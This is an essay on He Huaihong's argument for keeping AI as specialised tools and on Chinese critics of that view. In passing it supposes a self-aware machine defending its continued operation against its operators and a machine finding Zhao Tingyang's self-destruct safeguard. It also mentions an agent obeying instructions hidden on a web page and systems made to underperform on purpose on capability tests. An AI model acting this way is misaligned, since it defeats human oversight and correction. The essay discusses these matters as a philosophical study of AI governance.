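# He Huaihong's case for restricting machines' capacities, autonomy and self-awareness

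## He Huaihong's ethics and the Chinese debate on AI before 2018

He Huaihong (何怀宏; He is the surname) is a Chinese ethicist and a professor of philosophy at Peking University. In his writing on artificial intelligence, he argues that people should deliberately keep machines as specialised tools and refuse them general intelligence, a will of their own and self-awareness. He turned to technology after some three decades of work on moral duty, justice and the history of Chinese society. By then he had long settled his view of what people owe one another and which obligations come first.

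He Huaihong spent the 1980s mainly on Western philosophy and translated ten major works, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Huaihong He*. They include John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which he co-translated, and Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Rawls defends equal basic liberties and a distribution of wealth that favours the worst off, while Nozick defends a state that does little more than protect people from force and fraud. From the 1990s He wrote his own books, among them *A Theory of Conscience* (良心论) and two studies of how Chinese society chose its elite, *Hereditary Society* and *Selection Society*. According to a biographical note from the University of British Columbia, he has a doctorate from Renmin University and has led the ethics group in his department at Peking University. His essays are available in English in *Social Ethics in a Changing China*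 (2015).

### Minimal ethics

Minimal ethics (底线伦理, literally "bottom-line ethics") is He's view that ethics should secure a few basic duties binding on everyone before any ideal of the good life. He said in a talk in Washington in November 2015 that he had advocated minimum moral standards since the 1990s (Brookings Institution transcript, *The Chinese Discourse on Moral Decay in the PRC*, 2015).

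His argument starts from traditional Chinese morality, which expected officials to behave like sages and expected far less of ordinary people. In a society of equals, the same standard has to apply to everyone, so it must be a short list of duties that everyone can meet rather than sainthood. Anyone is free to live by a higher standard, he argues, but society as a whole should give precedence to the basic obligations and to "preventing the worst things from happening".

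In June 2008, He Huaihong published a newspaper essay, *从范美忠风波看道德底线问题*, about Fan Meizhong, a teacher who ran out of his classroom ahead of his pupils during an earthquake and later published a defence of what he had done. The essay treats a duty as something others may blame a person for not doing. People admire someone who dies to save another but can forgive someone who does not, so on this view Fan had no duty to give up his life. An office clerk could have run without blame, but a teacher has a professional responsibility for pupils, many of them minors, and Fan left without even a shout. He Huaihong thought the published defence made things worse because it turned one man's panic into a rule for others. He also faulted Fan's chief critic, who interrupted, swore at Fan and at one point walked out during a television debate, because the moral minimum includes letting others speak on equal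 terms.

The minimum includes some help for people in danger and the basic duties of a person's job, so it is not especially low. Cheng Li, the political scientist who chaired the Washington event, asked He whether he had lowered the standard because officials were too corrupt to meet a higher one. In the Brookings transcript, He responds by talking about institutions, which he thinks do more against corruption than firing individuals. The earthquake essay contains the better answer, because a minimum that obliges a frightened man to stop and warn a room full of children is a real demand that a person can fail to meet.

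In *New Principles*, first published as a Chinese article in 2012 and then as a chapter of the Brookings volume in 2015, He Huaihong begins his case for putting prohibitions first with equal treatment. If every person counts as a person, then certain ways of using people are forbidden, and he derives four rules: do not kill, do not steal, do not lie, do not commit sexual violence. He believes that every civilisation, religion and legal code contains rules of this kind. He also follows the ancient Confucian thinker Mencius, who traced the sense of what is right to shame and dislike, and concludes that this sense is first of all a prohibition on evil. In the 2008 essay, he adds a practical reason, recommending that we judge acts before characters because acts can be measured against fairly definite standards and a stranger's character cannot.

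Among the prohibitions, the one on killing has priority, and for this He has a separate argument from political philosophy. He's article *终点的回溯* (2016) is a reply to Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist who held that history ends in liberal democracy. He goes back to three European theorists of the social contract and takes one principle from each:

1. Thomas Hobbes supplies the preservation of everyone's life.
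2. John Locke supplies the protection of everyone's basic liberties.
3. Jean-Jacques Rousseau supplies equal welfare.

A society must satisfy the principles in order, so it may not take away basic liberties to pursue equal welfare, or sacrifice lives to pursue liberty. Rawls also ranks his principles, with liberty first, but He Huaihong puts life above liberty. The principle of life forbids killing and cruelty, and it requires that everyone have the material means to survive.

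He gives several reasons for separating the principle of life from that of liberty, though some liberals would call this redundant because the liberties already include a right to life. Life and liberty can conflict even in a modern society, as when an emergency justifies overriding someone's property rights to save other people. The principle of life also explains why people have accepted governments that were neither liberal nor democratic, because a state that ends the war of all against all benefits its subjects even if it fails them in other ways. History can also go backwards. His example is the eighth-century An Lushan rebellion, in which a few warlords with no new political ideas caused 36 million deaths, according to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom He cites. Historians dispute the figure, which relies on a collapse in the census returns, but the argument would hold with a much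 smaller one. He concludes that people must guard against disasters that could threaten the survival of civilisation itself. He wrote this about warlords and failing states, and the article does not mention machines, but the same concern would also apply to a technology that might be catastrophic.

A government that wants to restrict liberty can nearly always say that lives are at stake, and He's ranking of life above liberty makes that a respectable reason. He Huaihong is partly aware of this problem. He calls his position a conservatism with limits, which protects the lives of all and not the privileges of a ruling class. He presents the clashes between life and liberty as individual cases, but does not say who decides when such a case has arisen.

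He Huaihong separates norms, which settle what is right and wrong to do, from values, which concern what is good and worth pursuing. He doubts that anyone can now produce a fully universal account of the good. Norms of conduct are more promising, because a Buddhist, a Christian and an atheist can all refuse to murder without first agreeing on why life is worth living, and each can support the rule with their own beliefs. He told his Washington audience that he would still have a Chinese stomach after years in the West, and saw no harm in it. The agreement on norms may be more limited than he suggests. Societies that all condemn killing the innocent have differed enormously over war, execution and who counts as innocent, while he grants only that basic norms take slightly different forms in different cultures. He can still fairly claim that people agree more easily on what to prohibit than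 on what to pursue.

The 2012 article also makes a claim about humans that bears on machines, though He was thinking of the natural environment. He writes that only humans have consciousness and reason, which sets them apart from every other animal and thing and makes them the only moral agents, with a duty to look after everything else. A reasoning, self-aware machine would falsify the claim that only humans have these capacities. The article ends with a set of slogans, the last of which is "let things be things". In context, He is advising people to control their material desires, stop wasting resources and not become servants of what they own, rather than proposing a policy on robots.

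### Four terms

The debate about limiting machines depends on four ideas that people often confuse. Specialised AI is built for one bounded kind of task, such as reading medical scans. General intelligence is the ability to learn and act competently across most tasks humans can do. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own actions and, in the strong sense that worries He Huaihong, its own goals. Self-awareness, or self-consciousness, is a machine's awareness of itself as a distinct being with its own interests.

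General intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness can exist separately. A machine might draft a contract, diagnose a rash or plan a bridge as well as any professional, but act only when asked, take every goal from the person asking, and have no notion of itself as a being that could gain or lose by the answer. It would have general intelligence without self-awareness or autonomy in the strong sense. An argument against giving machines one of these properties therefore does not automatically apply to the other two.

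### The debate from 2016 to 2018

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in all three games. Go is an ancient Chinese game, and many experts had expected human players to stay ahead for years longer. AlphaGo was nonetheless a purely specialised AI that could not have played another game such as draughts.

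Two months after the Wuzhen match, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Hou (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of AI ethics research in China, counts about fifteen uses of the word "ethics" in the plan and notes that it lists laws and ethical norms among the "safeguard measures" for developing the technology. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, identifies the plan as the first document to discuss AI ethics in the People's Republic, with an emphasis on safety, reliability and controlled development. The plan's purpose was to advance AI, and it treated ethics as a way to support and guide that growth. Still, it gave philosophers an official reason to write about AI ethics, and Hou dates the boom in Chinese research on the subject from the plan's publication.

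Some of that research was about the nature of existing machines. Duan Weiwen argued in 2017 that the apparent agency of current AI was functional imitation, without will, self-consciousness or free will, and suggested the term "quasi-subject". On this view, the urgent questions are whether the people who design AI systems take responsibility for the effects on society as a whole, and how to divide blame between them and the people who control the systems.

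Du Yanyong had gone further in 2016, with three proposals for making AI safe: designing ethics into AI products, limiting the range of uses to which people put AI, and limiting its level of intelligence. The last two are capability limits, meaning rules that restrict what a machine can do rather than the goals it is trained to pursue. Du argued that developing AI carries unforeseeable risks even if machines never overtake humanity, the danger of which the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned. This is a sensible basis for caution, because it does not require anyone to believe in superintelligence. It is a weaker basis for limiting intelligence in particular, since a system with little intelligence can also do unforeseeable harm if it controls a power grid. Limiting the range of uses addresses that risk more directly. It also requires only a list of permitted uses, while limiting intelligence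 requires a way to measure it and someone to decide how much is too much.

Restricting a machine's capacities also raises the question of what it could still do. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu proposed in 2017 that a robot's first duty should be the Confucian virtue of loyalty, understood as doing its assigned role and nothing beyond it. On this view, a self-driving car should protect its passengers rather than sacrifice them to save a larger number of pedestrians. Fang Xudong objected in 2020 that a machine so tightly confined would need so little intelligence that it would no longer be artificial intelligence, only a machine. The objection seems overstated, because a system can be highly intelligent within a narrow role, as AlphaGo was. It has more force for open-ended roles such as nursing, where doing the job well means noticing things that are not in the job description.

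Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published the most dramatic proposal in 2018. He distinguished near dangers from a distant one. The near dangers included AI weapons, a world in which people no longer need each other, and unemployment, which he feared would deprive people of meaning as well as wages. The distant danger was a machine that could invent language and reflect on its own system as a whole. Zhao compared such a machine to a god and thought its arrival would end humanity's standing in the world. His technical remedy was a self-destruct program. According to Jeffrey Ding's summary in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of his newsletter of translations on Chinese AI policy, the program would go off when a system tried to modify its own programming. Zhao added that humans and superintelligent machines would need an almost unlimited supply of energy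 to avoid competing for it, and that the problem ultimately required a new kind of world politics.

Du's limits would stop anyone from building a very capable machine. Zhao's device would let machines become more capable but destroy any machine that rewrites itself. Zhao's approach leaves far more room for useful technology, but it relies on a device inside a machine that, by Zhao's own description, can examine its whole system and would presumably find the device.

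Neither man spoke for Chinese philosophy in general. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre, reports much less panic about existential risk in China than in the West. Many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machines will become more intelligent than people. Song also points to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions that do not put humans at the top of the universe, and some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to consider AI as a possible companion or friend. Peng Guoxiang drew the sharpest conclusion in a 2020 paper that Hou summarises. Peng argued that insisting AI must only ever be a tool under human control is human-centred thinking, and that it rules out a shared future before anyone has tried one. Hou's selective survey does not mention He, but He's 2012 article had already taken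 the opposing side by claiming that only humans are moral agents.

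## The argument of 2017 to 2022 for keeping machines as specialised tools

In March 2020, a Chinese publisher brought out the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a collection on AI by 17 thinkers. The book's announcement lists He Huaihong and Zhao Tingyang among them. He Huaihong later set out his worries about new technology in general in two journal articles, one on genetic engineering and one on human nature. Neither abstract mentions AI. The case against general, self-willed and self-aware machines is therefore partly a reconstruction that applies to machines what he wrote about other things. The reasons for refusing each trait are inferred from his principles, not quoted from him.

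### Acting before the harm

In *Ethical Motivations and Prevention of Negative Consequences in Genetic Engineering* (2020), He Huaihong argues that because the consequences of some technologies are hard to predict, modern ethics needs an element of "advance" (提前性). It should start earlier, by tracing the motives behind a technology and forecasting its results. He considers genetic engineering an especially serious case because it alters human life, human traits and heredity. He distrusts high ideals here as much as ordinary ambition, since perfectionist aims may not bring good results. He also considers experiments on human germ cells extremely risky, because the changes pass to descendants. He does not think scientists' self-discipline can contain the risk, so he wants governments to regulate more strictly by law.

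In his 2008 essay on the teacher who ran from the earthquake, He Huaihong preferred to judge acts because they are more definite. By 2020, he also wanted ethics to examine motives and likely results before anyone acts. The two positions are compatible, since he examines motives to foresee harm, not to judge people. But forecasts lack the definiteness of acts, so his later ethics loses some of the earlier one's main advantage.

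Chen Xiaoping, who headed the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, took nearly the opposite view in 2019. Hou reports that Chen said no firm evidence pointed to a future in which AI rules over people, and that the long-term risk called for objective research, not speculation. Chen also thought that new industries always have problems at first and that only further development removes them, so slowing an industry down delays the solution. This argument is reasonable for technologies whose failures people can repair but weak for a change that passes to the next generation. Part of the dispute over AI is about which of these it resembles.

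He Huaihong's next article, *Within the Limits of Human Nature* (2021), broadens the diagnosis to a serious imbalance between people's ability to control things and their ability to control themselves. He thinks the greatest dangers now may come from human beings. He writes that human nature can be good, but doubts that people can become perfect universally and without limit. He calls endless progress in a single direction a modern "myth", and blames it for pushing technology beyond what people can control and high-minded morality beyond what they can bear. He suggests cycles of improvement and constant rebalancing instead, a basic universal norm to restrain conduct, and a shift of ambition from material satisfaction to the life of the mind and spirit.

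The complaint about high-minded morality is familiar from minimal ethics, but the 2021 article adds a parallel with technology. In both cases, people set a goal without asking whether human beings as they are can live with it.

### From the premises to the limits

Together with his ranking of life above liberty and welfare, these articles supply most of an argument for capability limits:

1. Preventing disasters that could end civilisation comes before gains in liberty or welfare.
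2. People's power over things has outgrown their power over themselves.
3. Where a technology's consequences are grave and hard to predict, the law should restrain it in advance.
4. Machines with general intelligence, goals of their own or self-awareness would be a technology of this kind.
5. Society should therefore refuse machines these properties and keep them as specialised tools.

The first three premises are close to what He Huaihong says in his articles. The fourth introduces machines, and a critic such as Chen would dispute it.

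The first premise is also not enough to decide the matter, because a general machine might find treatments that a specialised one would miss, so people could die under either choice. The argument has to rest on the difference between losing some lives and losing the civilisation that protects all of them. Nor does the conclusion follow from the third premise alone, since restraint could mean licences and tests, as it does for medicines. To justify refusal, the argument must add that people could not regain control of a general machine after a mistake, so a test would come too late.

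### What each refusal is for

The main reason for refusing machines general intelligence is that the consequences are too hard to predict. A program that reads medical scans can fail badly, but its failures are limited to that task, and a hospital can work out most of the consequences beforehand. Nobody can do the same for a machine that can learn most human tasks. One of those tasks is designing better machines, which is the usual route to the singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves beyond human control.

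An autonomous will is a different danger, because the machine would choose what to use its abilities for. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route around a chair is autonomous in a weak and harmless sense, but it would be autonomous in the strong sense if it decided to do something other than clean. People cannot carry out the duty of care that He Huaihong assigned them in his 2012 article through machines whose goals they did not choose, and it would be hard to say who should be held responsible for the result.

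Self-awareness raises a problem of safety and a problem of duty. A machine aware of its own interests might defend them, including its continued operation, against the people who run it. Zhao Tingyang described a distant danger of this kind, a machine that can reflect on its whole system. The problem of duty follows from He's criteria. He bases moral agency on consciousness and reason, and his four prohibitions on the principle that every person counts as a person. A conscious, reasoning machine would have a strong claim to be included, and its owners might then wrong it by using it as a tool. So the time to restrict self-awareness is before such a machine exists, because enforcing the restriction afterwards could be wrong under the same ethics used to justify it.

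Some Chinese researchers doubt that machines without self-awareness can be classed simply as things. Hou describes Chen Xiaoping's account of an experiment with Jiajia, an interactive robot from the University of Science and Technology of China. Participants clearly felt that Jiajia was neither a person nor a thing. Dai Yibin argued in 2020 that a robot cannot be a moral agent because it has no mental states, but that it might become a moral patient, a being that others can treat rightly or wrongly. This could happen once the robot had mastered language and was, for example, caring for an old person, or once people had formed a meaningful relationship with it.

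If Dai is right, denying a robot self-awareness does not guarantee that it remains a mere tool. A defender of He's position could answer that the participants' feelings are evidence about the participants rather than the robot, and that affection for a robot does not give it interests that anyone could harm.

That answer seems right about moral status, but people who love a robot may still demand legal protection for it, and keeping machines as tools would mean refusing that demand.

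### Whether the argument needs all three

The refusals of self-awareness and autonomy overlap. Dai Maotang and Zuo Hui argued in a 2019 paper, which Hou summarises, that robots have no free will because they have no self-consciousness. On that view, refusing machines self-awareness would also deny them a will of their own, and a separate refusal of autonomy would be redundant. But a machine with no sense of itself might still acquire goals that nobody gave it, for instance if its training rewarded something slightly different from what its makers intended. The safety argument therefore requires a separate refusal of autonomy.

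The argument depends much less on denying machines self-awareness. A machine with narrow abilities and no goals of its own could do little damage merely by being aware that it exists. The better reason for denying machines self-awareness is the moral one, that people should not make a being and then use it in ways they would have to condemn.

Giving up general intelligence would be the greatest loss, because a general machine that wanted nothing could still do an enormous amount of useful work. He Huaihong's 2021 article nevertheless gives a reason against the compromise of building a general machine without a will or self-awareness. If the main danger comes from human beings, a perfectly obedient general machine is dangerous because of the people it obeys. His example of the An Lushan warlords illustrates the same danger in concentrated power.

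This reasoning also shows that the three refusals are not enough. A program that only guides missiles is specialised, obedient and unaware of itself, yet people can use it to kill on a large scale. Keeping machines specialised would have to be combined with limits on what people use them for, as Du Yanyong proposed in 2016.

### Limits before values

Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct agree with human values or intentions. If it worked perfectly, people could build very capable machines and rely on the goals the machines were trained to have. A limit on capabilities is supposed to hold even if that training fails.

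He Huaihong's ethics favours limiting machines before trying to give them good values, because a project to give them good values has to begin with the good, and he expects less agreement on the good than on norms. Hou reports that Wang Tian'en raised a similar difficulty in 2020, writing that it is already complicated to say which values a person should hold, and harder still to say which ones to instil in an AI. Wang proposed using a future superintelligent AI to help. Anyone who accepts He Huaihong's premises will object that people would have to trust the machine before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

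If his order of prohibitions carries over to machines, the first limit would be on violence, because the rule against killing has priority over the others. Engineers can impose this limit by training a robot not to kill or by denying it weapons and dangerous strength. A robot trained not to kill has to recognise what counts as killing in situations its makers never imagined. Wu Tongli made a related point in a 2020 criticism of JeeLoo Liu's rules for robots, which Hou also covers. Wu rejected the idea that a robot will stay out of moral trouble if it strictly applies a universal system of rules. Wu thought a machine that could judge a situation independently and adjust its rules would be truly autonomous and deserve recognition as a moral agent.

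Rules for machines present a difficulty, because the machine best able to apply them is the one that He wants nobody to build. Denying a robot a weapon avoids this difficulty, since the limit works even if the robot understands nothing. But this advantage is mostly confined to physical means. A system that gives advice can do serious harm with words, and it would be useless without them.

### Fang Xudong and the child at the well

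Fang Xudong was replying to Liu when he complained that a tightly restricted machine is no longer AI. Liu gives robots three rules in order of priority. In Hou's summary, a robot must first fulfil its assigned role. Second, where it has an alternative, it must not do what people would find most unpleasant or least prefer. Subject to those two rules, it should help people who are trying to improve morally, and refuse to help with plans that would bring out their evil qualities.

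Liu tests the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Under these rules, a robot that is the tram's driver or conductor diverts it, while any other robot does nothing. Liu thinks that if acting and not acting would both harm people, we would want the robot not to act.

Fang's complaint fails against a machine that is highly intelligent within a narrow role. It applies more to He Huaihong's position than to Liu's, because He Huaihong would also restrict the machine's intelligence. His best reply is to accept the description "only a machine". If it means something that people use and are responsible for, then that is what he wants, and it hardly matters whether anyone calls it intelligent.

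Fang's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that a robot that puts its role first may be morally indifferent. Fang cites Mencius, who says that anyone who saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. A robot employed to sweep the yard would instead keep sweeping. This should trouble He, who also draws on Mencius and whose moral minimum includes some help for people in danger.

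His 2012 view of moral agency allows an answer. Duties bind people, so whoever sets a robot to work near an open well must cover the well or equip the robot to stop and raise the alarm. This works for dangers people foresee, but a robot that could recognise any emergency would need something close to general intelligence. Defenders of a policy of specialised machines therefore have to accept that it will sometimes leave a person without help that a more general machine could have given.

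### Peng Guoxiang and Yang Qingfeng on coexistence

Peng Guoxiang argues from the old Chinese doctrine that all things form one body, which the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming used to extend sympathy from one's own family to birds, plants and even stones. According to Hou, Peng holds that fear of conscious AI presupposes a human-centred outlook, and that people should regard an AI with consciousness and feelings as a human-like creature that need not be a threat and might become a friend.

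Peng mostly advises on how to treat a conscious machine if there is one, while He Huaihong opposes making one, so a person could consistently accept both views. The doctrine of the unity of humans and nature does not settle the matter by itself either. Zhu Cheng started from the same doctrine in 2020 and described AI as, in one respect, an extension of human will, which fits a tool rather well. In her essay for Noema, Bing Song observes that AI is not a "natural" development, so the doctrine can be a reason to guide it and sometimes to suppress it.

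Peng is still right that the refusal rules out a possible good before anyone has tried it. He Huaihong's claim that only humans have consciousness and reason does not answer this, because even if it is true, it gives no reason to keep things that way. A better answer is that refusing to build a conscious machine is easier to undo than building one. People who refuse can change their minds later, but once they have built the machine, they may find that they have no right to switch it off.

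Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University, would reverse He's priorities. In an interview with 新民周刊 (2025), a Shanghai news magazine, Yang rejected a "complete tool theory" of humanoid robots and proposed treating them as a "potential other". Yang argued that people should settle basic matters, such as how far robots may interact with humans and what rights they have, and build in some rigid value alignment. But in Yang's view they should not restrict the robots' capacity to evolve, and should leave some room for unsupervised learning.

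In machine learning, "unsupervised" usually means that a system finds patterns in unlabelled data, which a specialised tool can do. A household robot also has to learn where the furniture is. He's position can allow this sort of learning, since it serves a task that someone has set, but not an unrestricted capacity to evolve. Under Yang's plan, values fixed at the start must keep governing a machine whose later abilities nobody has foreseen. The plan therefore depends on the alignment holding, and Yang gives up a safeguard that would matter most if the alignment failed.

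Yang's later article *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025) is more useful to He. In it, Yang disputes the idea that specialised AI, general intelligence and superintelligence are stages in the steady evolution of tools. Yang sees breaks in that development, including a technical one, where the tool becomes an agent, and a philosophical one, where the agent becomes a subject of knowledge. A break between tools and agents would give He's limit a natural place, whereas any limit on a perfectly smooth development would look arbitrary. However, Yang compares the whole process to a rock that has cracked without splitting apart. On that account the break is not a clean boundary, and anyone who wants to set the limit there still has to say which machines are on which side.

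## Whether the limits can be enforced, and the test set by AI since 2023

A rule against building certain machines works only if people follow it even when they would gain by breaking it, and He Huaihong's account of human nature gives little reason to expect that they will. He doubted scientists' self-discipline and people's self-control. He was writing about technology in general, but anyone who agrees with him should expect companies and customers to resist limits on AI.

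In 2020, He Huaihong proposed stricter law as the remedy. That may restrain a reckless laboratory inside one country, but it does much less about rivalry between countries, because there is no world state to end their conflict as he believes the state ended the war of all against all. His general principles also don't specify how an inspector would recognise a machine that has exceeded the limits.

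There is little evidence of what He Huaihong has thought about AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Berggruen Institute's profile lists his recent interests as ethics in the hi-tech era, civilisation and desire, and war and peace, but does not include a view on general-purpose models. It is uncertain whether he has kept, softened or strengthened his demand that machines be limited to specialised tools.

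In 2020, acting in "advance" could still mean declining to build something. General-purpose models are now in wide use, so keeping machines specialised would mean taking away tools that people rely on. A defender could drop this limit and keep the other two, allowing general models but denying them self-awareness and goals of their own. This would preserve most of the benefits, but it would give up the protection against people who use an obedient general machine to do harm.

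### Two machines under the three limits

The following illustration, which is not He Huaihong's, compares two invented machines. One reads medical scans for signs of disease. The other is a personal agent, a program that browses the web, sends email and makes purchases through accounts its owner has connected, sometimes without being asked.

The scan reader may be harder to check than it looks. It does one bounded task, a hospital sets its goal, and there is little reason to think it is aware of itself. But a company can build such a product by putting a general-purpose model behind an interface that accepts only scans, and anyone who gets past the interface has the general model. A serious limit on general intelligence would therefore have to apply to the model, and an inspector cannot tell whether the model meets that limit by watching it read scans.

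The agent is clearly not a specialised tool, since email and shopping alone cover a huge range of tasks. It is less clear whether it has general intelligence, which means competence across most of what humans can do. So "keep machines specialised" and "refuse machines general intelligence" are different rules. The first forbids the agent outright, but the second can't forbid it until somebody settles which tasks count and how well a machine must do them. The first rule is much easier to apply, but it would also forbid a phone assistant that sets alarms and translates menus, which poses little threat to civilisation.

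Autonomy is harder to judge. If the owner tells the agent to keep the kitchen stocked and it orders forty kilos of rice, it may have misread a recipe or followed an instruction that a merchant hid on a web page. In principle, it may also be pursuing a goal that its training gave it by accident. The order looks the same in each case. The agent clearly has autonomy in the weak sense, since it is built to choose its own steps. To find autonomy in the strong sense, an inspector would have to trace the purchase to the goal behind it, and there is no accepted test for that.

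There is no accepted test for self-awareness either. A system that learned language from people can produce fluent sentences about itself whether or not it is aware of anything. Public opinion is unlikely to help. Hou reports that Chen Xiaoping, whose team built the robot Jiajia, observed in 2020 that people usually do not care whether a robot's emotions are real. Chen thought this attitude was hard for specialists to support and asked whether society should accept or correct it. If self-awareness decides whether people may use a machine as a tool, society has good reason to correct this attitude.

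A regulator could avoid needing either of the missing tests by limiting what the agent can reach. The law could require the owner to approve each purchase, or bar the agent from having access to a bank account, and an auditor could check compliance from the records. This is the same approach as denying a robot a weapon, and it works fairly well here because the agent needs connected accounts to spend money or send email. But an agent that asks before every purchase saves its owner much less time, so companies would compete to relax the rule, and many customers would welcome that.

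### Writing the limits into law

To enforce limits like these, a legislature would have to forbid kinds of machines and not only kinds of uses. It could start with a ban on superintelligence, meaning machines that surpass people, though He Huaihong would set the limit at machines that match people, or lower. But a ban on superintelligence alone would apply only after someone had built it, so the law would also need to forbid machines that show earlier signs of it. Earlier signs will be present in more existing products.

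Critics could then complain that the ban criminalised AI people already use. A defender of He's limits could not call this a drafting error, because a rule that keeps machines specialised has to forbid personal agents. The defender would have to argue that the loss is worth bearing, and voters who have just connected their email accounts to an agent would be hard to persuade.

Somebody would also have to decide borderline cases, and He Huaihong's ranking of life above liberty leaves open who that would be. An agency that could ban a program for being too intelligent would have considerable power over what people may build and know, so it would need published criteria and a court that could overrule it.

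A narrower law could forbid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Because this is an activity rather than a trait, inspectors could check who or what wrote the training code and who approved each step. The law would still need a threshold, because an engineer who asks an AI system to fix a bug in the next model's code is already using AI, in a small way, to build better AI. It also wouldn't restrict personal agents. On He's premises, the law would be a useful partial measure against the most familiar route to the singularity.

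### The case for regulating by task

Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, objects to early, strict, across-the-board regulation. In *中国人工智能立法*, an article in the June issue of the journal Twenty-First Century (二十一世紀), Sun argues that "risk anxiety" should not lead China's coming AI law.

Sun divides the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into its two characters. 能 is outward ability, meaning what a system can do, how fast and how well. 智 is closer to judgement and includes understanding, reasoning, explanation and self-correction. Sun thinks many current systems have a lot of ability and too little judgement. The more a system behaves like a person, the more people overestimate what it understands, and this mistake becomes dangerous when the system is used in a hospital or a court.

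If Sun is right, a limit on intelligence could make some machines more dangerous. The agent that orders forty kilos of rice needs better judgement, and keeping it stupid would not help. Limiting its access to money would help, and Sun's approach allows that, because the law is supposed to match ability and judgement to the task. The requirements vary by field:

- In courts and schools, human judgement comes before efficiency.
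- In medicine, driving and the military, ability and judgement must both meet the standard, under hard safety constraints.
- In finance and public administration, protection against discrimination, audits and fair procedure come before efficiency.
- In media and industry, efficiency may come first, provided that companies respect copyright, truthfulness and workers' protections.

This suits the scan reader, which is used only in medicine. The personal agent might write to a doctor, move money and post an advertisement, and so fall under three sets of rules. Sun recognises a related weakness in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which classifies systems mainly by field of use and may regulate too little when highly autonomous systems create risks across fields.

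Sun's solution is to also consider a system's stage of development. Systems begin weak in both ability and judgement, then gain ability, then improve in judgement, until the two merge. Sun adapts these stages from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's account of how a human novice becomes an expert, and offers them only as an analogy. He Huaihong would probably not welcome the last stage, because improving a machine's judgement may make it less specialised. A scan reader could combine ability and judgement and still be specialised, but one of Sun's signs of judgement is transfer, which means applying what was learned in one field to another.

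Sun's signs of judgement could nevertheless help enforce a limit. Sun holds that the law cannot directly determine whether AI has a mind, and should test its observable performance in reasoning, explanation, transfer and self-correction. A regulator could use the same measurements to set a maximum instead of a minimum. But companies would then have a reason to make their systems do badly during the test, rather than show them at their best as they would to reach a minimum.

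Sun also accuses anxious critics of a conjunction fallacy for speaking as if bias, unemployment, privacy leaks, unclear liability and superintelligence must all arrive together, although the whole set is less likely than any one of them. The arithmetic is correct, but He Huaihong's argument requires only one catastrophe, and at least one of several risks coming true is no less likely than the most likely of them. The objection works against a law that imposes duties for every imaginable harm, but it has little force against a narrow rule meant to prevent an irreversible disaster.

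Sun has a stronger argument from proportionality, the legal principle that a measure must serve its purpose, do no more harm than necessary, and bring benefits that justify the harm it does. A ban on general-purpose systems would fail the second requirement if controls on weapons, money and laboratory equipment were enough. Defenders of the ban would have to show that such controls would fail, and how badly.

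### What delay would cost

Chen Xiaoping argues that holding back an industry only delays solutions, but in Hou's account this argument applies to misuse, where immature technology or missing ethical controls harm users through breaches of privacy, unsafe products or unfairness. Chen says that scientists, companies and regulators do not yet understand the ethical problems well enough and lack rules for them. The argument is good for harms of this kind, since hospitals will learn some of the weaknesses of an AI system that reads scans only by using it on their own patients.

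Chen discusses loss of control separately, as unlikely in the short term but something people must face in the long term. The argument about delay therefore does not count directly against a limit meant to prevent loss of control, though a ban on general systems could still delay the research Chen recommends.

Chen disagrees with He Huaihong more sharply over progress. Chen wants AI ethics to support a loop in which research leads to products, products create new social needs, and those needs prompt more research. One department would study technology that complies with ethical rules, and another would write and improve the rules. By He Huaihong's 2021 diagnosis, such a loop is part of the problem, because no one in it ever decides that people have enough. Chen also defends the loop on practical grounds, saying that many companies have to use AI because they cannot find enough people for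 simple, mechanical work that goes against human nature. But specialised tools can do much of that work, and He Huaihong could accept them.

One of Chen's premises in 2019, that predictions of AI ruling humanity did not come from AI experts, has since weakened. In March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and drafted a statement on red lines in AI, according to ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. The participants included Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who frequently advises the Chinese government. Experts are now among the people asking for limits, although the meeting does not prove that the danger is near.

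### Whether rival states would keep the limits

Chinese officials and institutions have also spoken openly about shared risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's seven highest officials warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained AI competition. At the Paris AI summit that February, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Someone there asked Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, why China had no AI safety institute. In *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, published by CISS, the Tsinghua University security centre she founded, Fu points to the association, a government-supported network, as China's equivalent.

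Fu (2025), in *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, is optimistic that China and the United States can keep AI under control. An undated commentary from Tsinghua CISS gives them a reason to try, which is that instability from AI-enabled cyber operations, biological research or autonomous weapons in one country can quickly spread to others. It recommends making AI safety an important topic at any future high-level meeting between the two countries.

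These statements are evidence of concern, but they fall well short of a commitment to keep machines specialised. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, considers the experts in the new Chinese association genuinely worried about catastrophic risk and eager for common international standards. It also describes AI safety in China as a potential priority that remains secondary to economic growth. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu describes Chinese policy as a balance between encouraging innovation and reducing risk. He Huaihong's ethics puts preserving life first and does not balance it against prosperity.

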